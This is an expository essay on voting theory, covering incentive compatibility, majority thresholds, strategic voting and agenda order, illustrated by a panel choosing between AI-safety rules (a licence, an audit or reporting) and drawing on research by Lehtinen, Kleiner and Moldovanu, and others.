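The body could settle for a Bayesian incentive compatible rule, under which honesty needs to be a member's best strategy only on average. Ehlers and colleagues prove that range voting fails even this test under mild assumptions about members' beliefs. Other rules pass it, and a decision between a reform and the status quo is the simplest example of what they can do.

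Each member has a value *v* for the reform. It is positive for supporters and negative for opponents, and its size is the member's intensity. Assume that members' values are independent, so that a member's own value is no guide to anyone else's. Let *q*(*v*) be the probability that the reform passes when a member reports *v*, averaged over what the others might report. Honesty must be best for a supporter with value *v* and for a supporter with value *w*:

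- *v* × *q*(*v*) ≥ *v* × *q*(*w*), so *q*(*v*) ≥ *q*(*w*).
- *w* × *q*(*w*) ≥ *w* × *q*(*v*), so *q*(*w*) ≥ *q*(*v*).

The two probabilities must therefore be equal, because all supporters want the reform to pass, however mild their support, and would all make whichever report made this more likely. The same argument applies to opponents. On average, a member's influence on the result doesn't depend on how strongly they support or oppose the reform.

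Intensity can still affect particular results. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) gives an example in which two members each value a reform at −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The reform passes if both support it, a coin toss decides if their values add up to zero, and otherwise the reform fails. A supporter has a 5/8 chance of seeing it pass, whether they value it at 1 or 2. Yet values of 1 and −1 lead to a coin toss, while 2 and −1 lead to rejection. Average welfare is the same as under a majority vote with a coin toss for ties.

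When members are alike in advance, meaning that everyone has the same chances of each possible gain or loss, no rule of this kind can beat a well-chosen majority threshold. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, give the formula. Let *n* be the number of members, *G* a supporter's average gain and *L* an opponent's average loss. With *k* yes votes, the reform is expected to raise total welfare if *k* × *G* is greater than (*n* − *k*) × *L*. The best threshold is therefore the smallest whole number *k* for which

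*k* > *n* × *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose eleven members vote on a stricter testing rule, and opponents lose twice as much on average as supporters gain. The formula gives 11 × 2/3, or 7.33, so the rule should need eight votes. If a supporter's average gain counts as 1, eight votes in favor give an expected gain of 8 and an expected loss of 6, while seven give a gain of 7 and a loss of 8.

The formula can also protect C in the running example. Suppose the audit is the existing rule and the body votes on replacing it with the licence. If supporters typically gain 0.1 and opponents lose 1, the formula gives 3 × 1/1.1, or 2.73, so the change should need all three votes. C's vote then keeps the audit in place. This protection comes entirely from what the body knew about typical gains and losses when it set the threshold, since the ballots contain no more information than before. Gershkov and colleagues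 extend this approach to three or more options, with a separate threshold for each.

These results depend on members' values being independent. In a three-member example from Schmitz and Tröger, a member who disagrees with the other two usually stands to gain or lose 3, while the others each stand to gain or lose 1. A rule that adopts the reform when an odd number of members support it then produces more welfare than majority voting and is still Bayesian incentive compatible, though the researchers consider the rule fragile.

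Members' views on AI safety are unlikely to be independent, since new evidence of danger may shift everyone's views. Schmitz and Tröger show that simple majority is still the best strategy-proof rule that treats members equally if this makes their values rise and fall together and neither option is favored in advance.

### Members with different stakes

Members of a real panel can usually be expected to have different stakes. A company that would have to redesign its products has more at stake than an observer who is curious about the outcome. The panel could give the company more votes, but many panels must treat their members equally. Azrieli and colleagues ask whether a rule that treats members equally and is Bayesian incentive compatible can ever gain from using intensity.

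With two members, a rule that uses intensity cannot do better than the best rule that only counts votes. Whatever the members' chances of gaining and losing, the best rule either requires both to vote yes or passes the reform with one yes vote. But the researchers prove that for every larger number of members, a rule that uses intensity does better in some cases than every rule that only counts votes.

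In the three-member example, the reform is equally likely to be worth 10 or −100 to each of the two members with high stakes. It is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the third member, who has low stakes.

The best rule that only counts votes requires unanimity, because when two members vote yes and one votes no, there is a two-thirds chance that the opponent is a high-stakes member who would lose 100. The rule that uses intensity also adopts the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, in any order.

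| Values of the two high-stakes members | Value of the low-stakes member | Probability | Total value of the reform | Unanimity | Rule using intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 1/8 | 21 | Adopts | Adopts |
| 10 and 10 | −1 | 1/8 | 19 | Rejects | Adopts |
| 10 and −100 | 1 or −1 | 1/2 | −89 or −91 | Rejects | Rejects |
| −100 and −100 | 1 or −1 | 1/4 | −199 or −201 | Rejects | Rejects |

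Average welfare under unanimity is 21/8, or 2.625. The additional case raises the average by 19/8, to 5. All the gain comes from preventing the low-stakes member from blocking a reform worth 20 to the others.

Keeping that member honest is difficult. If reporting −100 always blocked the reform, a low-stakes opponent would report −100 too. The rule therefore has a strange extra provision that also adopts the reform if all three members report −100. A low-stakes opponent who reports −100 gets the reform when both high-stakes members oppose it, and one who honestly reports −1 gets it when both support it. Each case happens a quarter of the time, so lying does not change the probability of adoption and the member gains nothing by it.

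Another provision adopts the reform when the reports are 1, 1 and −100. It removes the incentive for a high-stakes member to report 10 in the unlikely event that the reform is worth only 1 to them. Azrieli and colleagues allow a tiny chance of such events because their theorem requires every value to be possible for every member. The figures of 21/8 and 5 are the limits as that chance approaches zero.

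This balance depends on everybody knowing the probabilities. Suppose each high-stakes member is 60% likely to support the reform instead of 50%. If a low-stakes opponent honestly reports −1, the reform passes with probability 0.36. Reporting −100 reduces this to 0.16, so the opponent will lie. If the others are honest, the reform then passes exactly when each of them would lose 100 from it. At 40%, the two probabilities swap, and even a low-stakes supporter would do better by reporting −100.

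A body that knows its members this well could get the same welfare more simply, by requiring only the consent of the two high-stakes members. It would adopt the reform in the same two cases, and average welfare would again be 5. The intensity reports do little more than identify those members without naming them, because anyone who knows that a high-stakes member supports the reform already knows that it is almost certainly worth 10 to that member. The example is therefore a good argument for finding out in advance who has the most at stake, but a weaker one for asking members how strongly they feel.

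### The continuity objection

Rules that use intensity may also be too sensitive to small changes in what members report. Ehlers and colleagues (2020) study continuous rules, under which a slight change in a member's reported utilities, with the ranking unchanged, only slightly changes the probabilities of the results. They prove that a strategy-proof rule that meets a strict version of this condition must ignore intensity, even if it uses lotteries.

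The lottery described earlier does not meet the strict version. Suppose A's utilities are 0.001 for the licence, 0.0009 for the audit and 0 for reporting. Lowering the audit's figure to 0.0001 barely changes A's report, but it cuts the audit's chance from 45% to 5%. Ehlers and colleagues regard this as a defect because small mistakes could have large effects.

*Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) describes the strict condition as strong. A body can avoid the problem by fixing the scale. If every member must score their best option 1 and their worst 0, nobody's scores can all be close to zero, and the lottery changes only gradually as A's score for the audit changes. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes that members may report utilities on any scale.

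A fixed scale leaves out how much each member has at stake overall, but a strategy-proof rule could hardly have used that information anyway. Ehlers and colleagues show that, even without assuming continuity, multiplying all of a member's utilities by five does not change the result of such a rule, except for a negligible set of reports. The result may depend on whether A values the audit almost as much as the licence, but it cannot depend on whether A has five times as much at stake as C.

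For Bayesian incentive compatible rules, the theorem restricts only the probabilities that each member expects, averaged over the others' reports. With two options, those probabilities are already the same however strongly the member supports an option, so the theorem does not rule out the example from Azrieli and colleagues. The example's reliance on exact probabilities is a more serious weakness. The theorem matters more with three or more options, where Kim found that a Bayesian incentive compatible rule using intensity can produce more welfare than any rule based on rankings, if the options look equally promising in advance.

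### Why a sequence of ballots has the same limits

Holding several ballots instead of one doesn't escape these limits, though it may seem to give members more chances to show intensity. Suppose each member has a plan for how to vote at every stage, and no member can do better by changing plans while the others keep theirs. A clerk could replace the ballots by asking members for their utilities and then casting the votes their plans require. Lying to the clerk would amount to switching plans, which by assumption doesn't help, so every member may as well be honest. When they are, the result is the same as if they had voted themselves.

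Economists call this argument the revelation principle, and Schmitz and Tröger use it to extend their conclusions from honest reports to any game the members might play. A Bayesian incentive compatible rule can therefore achieve anything that a sequence of ballots can. In a vote between two options, for example, a strong supporter has no more influence on average than a mild one, however many rounds there are.

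The stricter standard is no easier to meet. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved his theorem for every procedure that doesn't involve chance, whatever actions it asks people to take. In Vlek's summary, if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and always gives everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do, one person can dictate the outcome. So when the body votes on the licence, the audit and reporting in sequence, a member's best vote must sometimes depend on what other members will do.

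Any information about intensity in a sequence of ballots must therefore come from members' beliefs about how the others will vote, from what the body already knew when it set the required majorities, or from a limited stock of votes.

A limited stock can partly replace payments, because a voter who exaggerates on one decision has less left for the others. Schmitz and Tröger cite a result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showing that a group linking enough independent decisions of the same kind can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible welfare.

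## Amendment votes under uncertainty: how intensity enters the result

Under the amendment procedure, members who are unsure how others will vote may back an acceptable second choice rather than risk losing it by voting for their favourite. In 1981 the political scientist James Enelow modelled such a vote as a choice between two gambles. *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas* (Lehtinen, 2007) uses Enelow's model to compare the welfare that strategic and sincere voting produce.

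Suppose the audit meets the licence on the first ballot and the winner meets reporting. Everyone votes sincerely on the last ballot, when only two options are left. On the first ballot, however, A has to guess how each option would do against reporting. Let *p*(licence) be the probability, in A's estimation, that the licence would beat reporting, *p*(audit) the same for the audit, and *u* A's utility for the audit. A's utility is 1 for the licence and 0 for reporting, so A's two possible votes have these expected values:

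- A vote for the licence: *p*(licence) × 1
- A vote for the audit: *p*(audit) × *u*

A should therefore vote for the audit if *u* is greater than *p*(licence) / *p*(audit).

One of Lehtinen's examples uses the same utilities as the running example. All three members think the licence has a 0.7 chance of beating reporting and the audit a 0.9 chance, so the cutoff is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A and B value the audit at 0.9, so they vote for it, expecting 0.81 from the audit and 0.7 from the licence. C votes for the audit whatever C believes, because the worst result if the audit advances (reporting, at 0.9) is as good as the best result if the licence does. The audit wins the first ballot 3-0 and then beats reporting 3-0.

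Total welfare is 2.8, compared with 2 under sincere voting. A and B each get 0.9 instead of 1, because the licence would have won if they had stuck with it. They switch to protect themselves against reporting, and C benefits.

This result depends on A and B underestimating the licence's chance of beating reporting, which was certain. If they had known that, their cutoff would have been at least 1 and neither would have switched. An estimate of 0.7 is rather pessimistic in a body of three, because A will vote for the licence on the last ballot, so the licence can lose only if B and C both prefer reporting. If A considers B and C equally likely to prefer reporting, independently of each other, a 30% chance that both do means about a 55% chance for each.

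### What the vote reveals

A's vote on the first ballot shows only whether A's utility for the audit is above A's own cutoff. A would vote the same way with a utility of 0.79 or 0.99. Two members with the same utilities can also vote differently. If B thought the licence had a 0.85 chance of beating reporting, B's cutoff would be 0.94, and B would vote for the licence while A voted for the audit. An observer also cannot recognise a strategic vote, because three members who all ranked the audit first would produce the same three-to-nothing result.

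The cutoff depends on A's beliefs about which policy will win, not on C's losses. With a cutoff of 0.78, A and B would vote for the licence if they valued the audit at 0.6, even though the audit would give a higher total (2.2 against 2). If they thought the licence had only a 0.3 chance of beating reporting, the cutoff would be 0.33, and they would vote for the audit even if they valued it at only 0.4, when the licence would give the higher total (2 against 1.8).

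Uncertainty alone doesn't bring intensity into the vote. Lehtinen points out that members who knew nothing about one another would give each option an even chance against reporting, and so would vote sincerely. A and B switch only if they have some reason to think the audit is more likely to beat reporting.

Members who rank reporting second do best by voting sincerely. A member who ranks reporting first wants it to face the weaker opponent on the last ballot. Suppose such a member values reporting at 1, the audit at *u* and the licence at 0, and has the same beliefs as the others. A vote for the audit has an expected value of 0.9*u* + 0.1 and a vote for the licence has an expected value of 0.3, so the member votes for the licence if *u* is below 0.22. Two members who both rank the audit second can therefore vote differently, depending on how strongly they prefer it to the licence.

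### When members' beliefs are badly wrong

Another of Lehtinen's examples in effect replaces B with a new member, D. D ranks the licence first but prefers reporting to the audit, perhaps because D thinks audits give false reassurance.

| | Licence | Audit | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Member C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Member D | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The licence is now both the Condorcet winner and the welfare-best option. But suppose the members think the licence has a 0.3 chance of beating reporting and the audit has a 0.7 chance. A's cutoff is 0.43, so A votes for the audit, as does C. The audit wins by two votes to one and then beats reporting by the same margin.

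Total welfare falls slightly, from 2 to 1.9, but A would also have switched if the audit had been worth only 0.5 to A, and the total would then have fallen to 1.5. In both examples, A gives up the licence because A underestimates it. The welfare effects differ because B loses only 0.1 when the audit replaces the licence, while D loses 1, and A knows neither figure. Lehtinen advises members who consider their information highly unreliable to vote sincerely.

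Strategic voting can also benefit the member who does it. In Lehtinen's third example, A values the audit at 0.8. A second member values the audit at 1, reporting at 0.1 and the licence at 0, and a third values reporting at 1, the licence at 0.9 and the audit at 0. There is no Condorcet winner, because the licence beats the audit, the audit beats reporting and reporting beats the licence.

If everyone votes sincerely, the licence wins the first ballot and then loses to reporting, which gives a total of 1.1. If A expects this and votes for the audit, the audit wins both ballots. A then gets 0.8 instead of 0, and the total rises to 1.8. The licence would give a total of 1.9, but it cannot beat reporting on this agenda.

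### Why strategic votes can favour the better option

In a larger body, some members on each side vote for their second choice. Suppose those who rank the licence first typically value the audit at 0.9, while those who rank the audit first typically value the licence at only 0.2. More of the first group will switch, so the audit gains more votes than it loses. Lehtinen calls this mechanism counterbalancing. An option that many people like almost as much as their favourite attracts strategic votes, and its high second-choice utilities also raise its total welfare.

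His example with 29 voters shows how this can reverse a result. Applied to the three rules, the licence would beat the audit by 16 to 13 and then reporting by 17 to 12 if everyone voted sincerely. But the audit has the highest total welfare, at 15.43, compared with 13.88 for the licence and 12.85 for reporting. The six people who rank the audit second value it at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.35 for the licence among the eleven who rank it second.

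With strategic voting, one person switches from the audit to the licence and four switch from the licence to the audit. The audit wins by 16 to 13 and then beats reporting by 15 to 14. Only two of the four who switch to the audit rank it second and like it almost as much as the licence. The other two rank it last and hope reporting will beat it easily.

Luck plays some part in the result, because each person in the example has a slightly wrong idea of how the others will vote. The two licence supporters who switched had signals that overstated the audit's chances. If every signal had been accurate, neither would have switched. But two people who ranked the audit last would still have voted for it strategically, and it would have won the first ballot 15 to 14.

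### Lehtinen's simulations

Lehtinen then tested whether strategic voting raises welfare in general. He simulated 10,000 votes, each with 201 members, for every combination of assumptions. All six rankings of the three options were equally likely, which produces many close votes and so exaggerates how often strategic voting matters. He accepts this because he wanted to measure the consequences of strategic voting rather than its frequency.

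Members receive noisy signals about how the audit and the licence would do against reporting. Suppose 108 of the 201 members prefer the audit to reporting and 93 prefer reporting, so the audit leads by 15 votes. Each member sees this lead plus a random error. At a noise level of 1, the typical error is about 14 votes, which is also the typical size of a lead when rankings are random. Lehtinen varied the noise level from 0 to 1.6.

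Members know how noisy their signals are and allow for it. Let *s* be the lead a member sees, divided by the square root of the number of members, and let ε be the noise level. The member's belief that the option will win is

Φ(*s* / (ε√(1 + ε²))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. Someone who sees a lead of 15 votes thinks the option has a 77% chance of winning at a noise level of 1, and a 64% chance at 1.6.

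The results depend most on how intensity varies with members' rankings. In the simplest setting, members place their second choice halfway between their worst and best options on average, whichever option it is. Lehtinen then raised the audit's value for members who ranked it second, up to an average of three quarters of the way from their worst option to their best. He lowered the licence's value for members who ranked it second, down to an average of one quarter of the way. Nobody's ranking changed, so sincere votes stayed the same.

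When intensities were evenly spread, strategic and sincere voting produced almost the same average utility. When intensities shifted towards the audit and away from the licence, even slightly, strategic voting did better. The gain was smaller when members had complete information, because their votes then depended only on rankings. Otherwise, the quality of their information made little difference. Average utility was highest when the shift was strong and signals were very noisy.

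The averages in these tests all lay between 0.51 and 0.535 on a scale from 0 to 1. The range is narrow partly because there was little to gain. Under Lehtinen's assumptions, adopting the audit every time would give an average of about 0.54 in the most favourable setting, compared with 0.50 for reporting and 0.46 for the licence.

The next table includes his other settings. For the successive procedure, the audit is first on the agenda, followed by a choice between the licence and reporting.

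| Procedure | How intensities vary | Effect of strategic voting on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Evenly spread | Almost none |
| Amendment | Strong for the audit, weak for the licence | Gain, larger as the difference grows |
| Amendment | Strong for the audit, weak for reporting | Much smaller gain |
| Amendment | Strong for reporting, weak for the audit | Gain |
| Successive | Strong for the audit | Gain in every setting |
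| Successive | Weak for the audit, strong for the licence | Loss when the difference is large |

The gain is much smaller when reporting is the weakly supported option, because reporting always reaches the last ballot and strategic votes on the first cannot remove it. It wins about half the time.

### The successive procedure

Under the successive procedure, a member whose second choice comes up first must choose between accepting it and waiting for their first choice. If the audit comes first in the running example, A votes yes when *u* is greater than *p*(licence). With *p*(licence) at 0.7, A and B both vote yes, and the body adopts the audit on the first ballot. If A and B knew nothing about the other members and gave the licence an even chance, they would vote yes whenever the audit was worth more than 0.5 to them. This happens to be the same condition under which the audit is the welfare-best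 option.

Only members who rank the first option second have a reason to vote strategically, which means voting for it. This helps when the option has strong support. If everyone votes sincerely, only about a third of Lehtinen's voters support the first option, so it rarely wins, however much the others like it.

When the first option has weak support, it usually loses, which is good for welfare. Strategic votes sometimes make it win, and this lowers total welfare. Lehtinen notes that strategic voting does about as well in this case as when the first option has strong support, but sincere voting does even better.

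### Other utility scales and uneven strategic voting

All these results depend on adding up different people's utilities, so Lehtinen also tried other ways of comparing utilities between people. Redrawing the top and bottom of everyone's scale at random made almost no difference. He then shrank some groups' scales by up to half and stretched others' by up to half, giving some members three times as much weight as others with the same original scale. When the extra weight went to people who ranked the licence second, average utilities fell, but strategic voting still did better than sincere voting. Raising or lowering all of a group's utilities by the same amount had little effect.

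These tests are reassuring for a body whose members' stakes differ moderately. They don't cover cases where A and B have more than five times as much at stake as C, which is when the licence becomes the welfare-best option in the running example.

The more serious qualification is that everyone in the main simulations was prepared to vote strategically. If only some members vote strategically, and they are spread evenly across the rankings, the gains are similar but smaller. If only certain groups do, the strategic votes no longer offset one another, and Lehtinen expects smaller gains or even losses. This could easily happen on an AI safety panel. If the developers rank reporting first and pay someone to predict the votes, while the other members vote sincerely, the only strategic votes will come from developers trying to give reporting a weak opponent.

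### More than three options

*Strategic Voting and the Degree of Path-Dependence* (Lehtinen, 2014) extended the amendment model to any number of options and any order of voting. Members now have to predict how others, who may also be voting strategically, will vote on the intermediate ballots. In some settings, members receive noisy information about the options' total utilities as well as about rankings, because strongly supported options tend to attract more strategic votes.

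With four and six options, strategic voting still selected the welfare-best option more often than sincere voting did, averaged over all possible orders. Its success rate fell only slightly as the number of options rose. Unreliable information again produced better results than almost perfect information.

Lehtinen gradually increased the strength of simulated voters' support for one option without changing their rankings. With four options, a modest increase made it the welfare-best option in 94.8% of votes, but did not attract enough strategic votes for it to win that often. The welfare-best option therefore won less often at first, then more often as support grew stronger. An option can be best for the group even when few voters like it enough to switch from their favourite.

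Strategic voting also makes the order of the ballots matter more when there is a Condorcet winner. Unlike sincere members, strategic ones may eliminate that option early, but they always choose it if it enters on the last ballot. A body that wants uncertainty to favour the audit therefore cannot leave the licence until last. Without a Condorcet winner, strategic voting makes the order matter less, because votes converge on the welfare-best option. On average, it made the order matter more in the simulations, where about 70% of votes had a Condorcet winner even with six options.

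### Thinking about the cases where a vote matters

A's vote on the first ballot changes the result only if the other votes split evenly. Kleiner and Moldovanu, in *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, argue that a member should therefore work out what would happen next in that case. In Enelow's model, A estimates how the audit and the licence would do against reporting without considering what an even split would reveal about the other members.

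This changes the result in the running example. Suppose A expects B and C to vote sincerely. A's vote matters only if one of them supports the licence and the other supports the audit. When preferences are single-peaked, anyone who prefers the licence to the audit must rank reporting last. That person and A would then form a majority for the licence over reporting, so A should vote for the licence. B can reason in the same way, and the body adopts the licence after all.

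The argument works for any odd number of members. If the others split evenly, half of them prefer the licence to reporting, and A's vote completes the majority. But the argument depends on the others voting sincerely, because a supporter of reporting might vote for the licence in the hope of beating it later.

Lehtinen agrees that members should choose as if their votes mattered, but thinks it is irrational for them to change their beliefs on that assumption. He argues that people with a poor idea of others' preferences could end up worse off than if they had voted sincerely. This objection is weak because the same thing can happen in his own model, as the example with D shows. If A trusts the assumptions behind the calculation, A loses useful information by ignoring what an even split would reveal.

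More plausibly, many people will not reason this way. An even split would also reveal less in Lehtinen's simulations, where preferences need not be single-peaked and a third of the people who prefer the licence to the audit like reporting best. But the problem is serious for a body choosing among rules that range from strict to loose, because the strategic gain in the running example disappears if A and B fully think through their votes.

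### Equilibrium and straw polls

Ordeshook and Palfrey (1988), in *Agendas, Strategic Voting, and Signaling with Incomplete Information*, study equilibria, in which each member votes as well as possible given their beliefs and the others' strategies. They prove that under uncertainty the Condorcet winner can lose even if almost everyone on the committee ranks it first. Such an option will often also be the best for welfare, so uncertainty can do harm as well as good. Lehtinen objects that members in their model consider only three of the six possible rankings, which he finds implausible for people who are uncertain about one another.

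Kleiner and Moldovanu give a simpler example with single-peaked preferences and the same agenda, in which members vote first between the licence and the audit, then between the winner and reporting. Each of the three members gets the same utility, *v*, from their second choice. If *v* is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which members who rank reporting first and the licence last vote for the licence on the first ballot, and everyone else votes sincerely. When the two rankings that put the audit first are equally likely, this equilibrium requires *v* to be at most 0.5.

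Suppose each rule is one member's favourite and *v* is 0.4. The audit is the Condorcet winner, with a total of 1.8, but the supporters of the licence and of reporting vote together to remove it on the first ballot. The audit's supporter then decides the last ballot, and either result gives a total of only 1.4. Intensity again affects the votes, but this time the group loses its best compromise, because the audit is worth so little to the supporter of reporting that this member takes the risk of voting against it.

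Ordeshook and Palfrey also show that non-binding straw polls can change the final result. In the running example, an honest poll comparing the licence with reporting would show the licence winning by two to one. A and B would no longer need to protect themselves against reporting, so they would vote for the licence, and total welfare would fall from 2.8 to 2. In the example with D, the same poll would correct A's mistake and raise the total from 1.9 to 2. A chair who wants to maximise welfare would need to know the members' intensities before deciding whether to hold a poll.

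A 1978 experiment by Plott and Levine suggests that polls can matter in practice. Committees of 21 people chose among five options, with each member knowing only their own payoffs. The researchers designed most of the agendas to steer the committees away from the Condorcet winner, and they usually predicted the result correctly. The one exception was a committee that held a straw poll on the later ballots and then chose the Condorcet winner.

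### How often people vote strategically

Plott and Levine explained their participants' votes with three rules of thumb. People might vote for the side containing their favourite option, avoid the side containing their least favourite, or choose the side with the higher average payoff. Only the last rule uses intensity, and the audit would still lose under it here, because A's average payoff is 0.5 for the licence and reporting but 0.45 for the audit and reporting.

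Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, tested strategic voting with a simpler agenda. Each committee had nine members and met ten times. If we relabel the experiment's options as the three rules, three members ranked the licence first, then the audit, then reporting. Three ranked the audit first, then reporting, then the licence, and three ranked reporting first, then the licence, then the audit. Members first voted between the licence and the audit, then between the winner and reporting.

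If everyone voted sincerely, the licence would win the first ballot by six to three and then lose to reporting by the same margin. The three members who ranked the licence first could avoid this by voting for the audit, which would beat reporting by six to three. None of the 24 people in this position across eight committees did so at the first meeting.

Committee members learned to vote strategically with experience, though some never did. When members kept the same preferences for at least two meetings in a row, every committee eventually chose the strategic result, whether or not members knew how many people held each ranking. When the researchers reassigned preferences before every meeting, this happened only in committees that had that information, and less reliably. Eckel and Holt conclude that repeating the same preferences encouraged strategic voting more than making them public did.

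A standing committee that votes on similar rules every year may therefore see more strategic voting than a panel that meets once. But its members may also learn one another's rankings, in which case intensity stops affecting their votes. The experiment tested whether people could look ahead to the next ballot, but not whether those who cared less about the difference between two options were more likely to switch, as Lehtinen's results require.

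Looking ahead was difficult even with much better information. In *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, Herzberg and Wilson (1988) put each participant on a committee with four computerised members. They told participants how the computers ranked the options and that the computers would always vote sincerely. With four, six or eight options, committees reached the sincere result more often than the strategic one. Participants with more practice were no more likely to vote strategically.

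Intensity can also affect a committee's choice without any strategic calculation. In a 1984 experiment by Eavey and Miller, three-member committees chose a fair option in eight of ten cases. In the other two, they chose the option predicted by a theory based only on rankings. Salant and Goodstein later suggested that people may not bother to insist on small gains. If A and B ignored differences of 0.1, they would have no reason to replace the audit with the licence, even if they knew exactly how everyone would vote.

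Outside the laboratory, systematic studies of legislatures have found strategic voting to be rare, according to Kleiner and Moldovanu. This may be because sincere voting is the best strategy on some agendas, or because legislators have to follow their party or explain their votes to constituents. Members of a stakeholder panel could face similar pressure. If the panel publishes its votes, A and B may have to explain to the safety researchers they represent why they voted against the licence, which makes them less likely to switch to the audit.

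## Choosing the order of the votes

Whoever sets the order of the ballots can sometimes choose the result. How often this works depends on what the members know about one another and on whether one option beats all the others.

### When members know one another's rankings

Members who know everyone's ranking can use backward induction, which means working backwards from the last ballot to find which vote at each stage leads to the result they prefer.

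Under simple majority rule, a Condorcet winner wins whatever the order of the votes, provided that voters reason by backward induction. In the running example, the licence wins any last ballot that includes it. On the ballot before that, at least one side still contains the licence and so leads to it. The other side leads either to the licence or to an option that the majority likes less. The majority therefore votes for a side that leads to the licence, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier ballot. A chair who can change the order but not the list of options cannot change the outcome.

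The chair becomes powerful when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three members rank the rules like this:

- Member 1: audit, licence, reporting
- Member 2: licence, reporting, audit
- Member 3: reporting, audit, licence

The audit beats the licence, the licence beats reporting, and reporting beats the audit, each by two votes to one. These preferences are not single-peaked, because Member 2, like D in the earlier example, prefers both the strictest and the loosest rule to the one in between.

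Suppose the body uses the amendment procedure, with the audit against the licence on the first ballot and the winner against reporting on the second. The audit would lose to reporting, but the licence would beat reporting, so the first ballot is effectively a choice between reporting and the licence. Members 1 and 2 prefer the licence, so Member 1 votes against the audit, their favourite. If everyone voted sincerely, the audit would win the first ballot and reporting would win the second.

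| Procedure and order | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment, reporting last | Reporting | Licence |
| Amendment, licence last | Licence | Audit |
| Amendment, audit last | Audit | Reporting |
| Successive, audit first | Licence | Audit |
| Successive, licence first | Reporting | Licence |
| Successive, reporting first | Audit | Reporting |

The chair can get any of the three rules adopted under either procedure, but has to know how the members will vote. Under the amendment procedure, a chair who wants the audit should put the licence last if the members look ahead, and the audit last if they don't.

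### When members know only their own preferences

Kleiner and Moldovanu ask which voting orders make sincere voting safe for members who don't know one another's preferences. They assume that preferences are single-peaked, so the options lie on a line, and find that sincere voting is safe if the order meets two conditions.

One is convexity, which means that the options on each side of every ballot must form an unbroken stretch of the line. If the licence and reporting are on the same side, the audit must be there too, because it lies between them.

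The other condition, monotonicity, is roughly that moving further towards an extreme never requires fewer votes than the previous move in that direction. Using a simple majority on every ballot satisfies this.

To see what can go wrong otherwise, suppose a three-member body uses the successive procedure and votes first on the licence, which needs two votes, and then on the audit, which needs all three. A member who ranks the audit first and the licence second votes against the licence. If a second member favours the licence and the third favours reporting, both the licence and the audit fail and reporting wins. The first member would have done better by voting for the licence.

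When both conditions hold, even a member who knows everyone's preferences cannot gain by voting insincerely, as long as the others vote sincerely. If every ballot uses simple majority, the Condorcet winner is adopted.

The proof depends on when one member's vote can change the result. Suppose eleven members vote by simple majority between the stricter rules and the looser ones. A member whose favourite is among the stricter rules can change the result only if the other ten split five to five.

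In that case, only five of the others have favourites on the strict side, so at most five will support any later move to a stricter rule. The member can stop every such move by voting against it, which guarantees them at least the loosest rule on the strict side. They prefer that rule to everything on the loose side because preferences are single-peaked, so they lose nothing by voting for the side that contains their favourite.

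This argument covers the successive procedure, where no option appears on both sides of a ballot. Kleiner and Moldovanu prove the same result for the amendment procedure. They also show that a group of members cannot gain by voting insincerely together, which matters if several companies on a panel coordinate their votes. What members learn between ballots does not matter either, so the body can publish each vote as it happens without giving anyone a reason to change strategy.

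The guarantee is still weaker than that of a strategy-proof rule, because it assumes that the others vote sincerely. If some of them don't, a member may do better by voting insincerely too.

### Why extreme options should come first

In practice, convexity means voting on the extremes first. Under the successive procedure, each ballot should be on either the strictest or the loosest remaining rule. Under the amendment procedure, each ballot should be between those two.

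In the running example, the first ballot is therefore between the licence and reporting, and the second is between the winner and the audit. If the licence wins the first ballot, A will end up with the licence (worth 1 to A) or the audit (worth 0.9). If reporting wins, A will end up with the audit (0.9) or reporting (0). A votes for the licence regardless of what A believes about the other voters or how much A values the audit. The same is true of B.

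C votes for reporting. C's vote would matter only if A and B split, and the audit would then win the last ballot against either option. But A and B both vote for the licence, so it beats reporting by two votes to one and then beats the audit by the same margin.

Starting with a vote between the audit and the licence breaks the convexity condition. If the licence wins, the remaining options are the licence and reporting, without the audit that lies between them. A therefore has to weigh the risk of ending up with reporting against the value of the audit, so the intensity of A's preferences can affect A's vote, as in Enelow's model. Putting the audit first under the successive procedure also breaks the condition, because a member who rejects the audit may get either extreme.

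Some legislatures routinely create such holes. Kleiner and Moldovanu point out that when the US Congress chooses between a bill, an amended version and the status quo, it always leaves the status quo until the last ballot. If the law already required reporting, Congress would first vote between the licence and the audit. According to *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, the Swiss parliament starts with the proposals that differ least from each other, which is almost the opposite of starting with the extremes.

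A designer therefore has to choose between a predictable majority result and one that can reflect how strongly members feel but depends on their beliefs. In the running example, voting on the extremes first gives up 0.8 of total welfare. Voting on the audit early may avoid this loss, but only while A and B underestimate the licence's chance against reporting. In other bodies, an early vote on the compromise can eliminate it even when it is both the Condorcet winner and the option with the highest total welfare.

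Voting on the extreme options first is the better default for a body that knows little about how strongly its members hold their preferences. A body that does know this can use tools that are more dependable than a misunderstanding that happens to help, such as requiring different majorities for different options.

### Four or more options

A simple list can describe a convex order for the amendment procedure when there are three rules on a line, but not when there are four, because the second pairing then depends on the result of the first ballot. Suppose the body adds a ban on new models, which is stricter than the licence. The first ballot should be between the ban and reporting. If the ban wins, the second should be between the ban and the audit, because the audit is now the loosest rule left. If reporting wins, the second should be between reporting and the licence.

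In *Voting Agendas and Preferences on Trees* (2022), Kleiner and Moldovanu extend the theory to options that do not lie on a line. They place the options on a branching diagram and assume that, along every path, members like options less the further they are from their favourite. A Condorcet winner still always exists, and sincere voting is still safe if the options on each side of every ballot form a connected part of the diagram.

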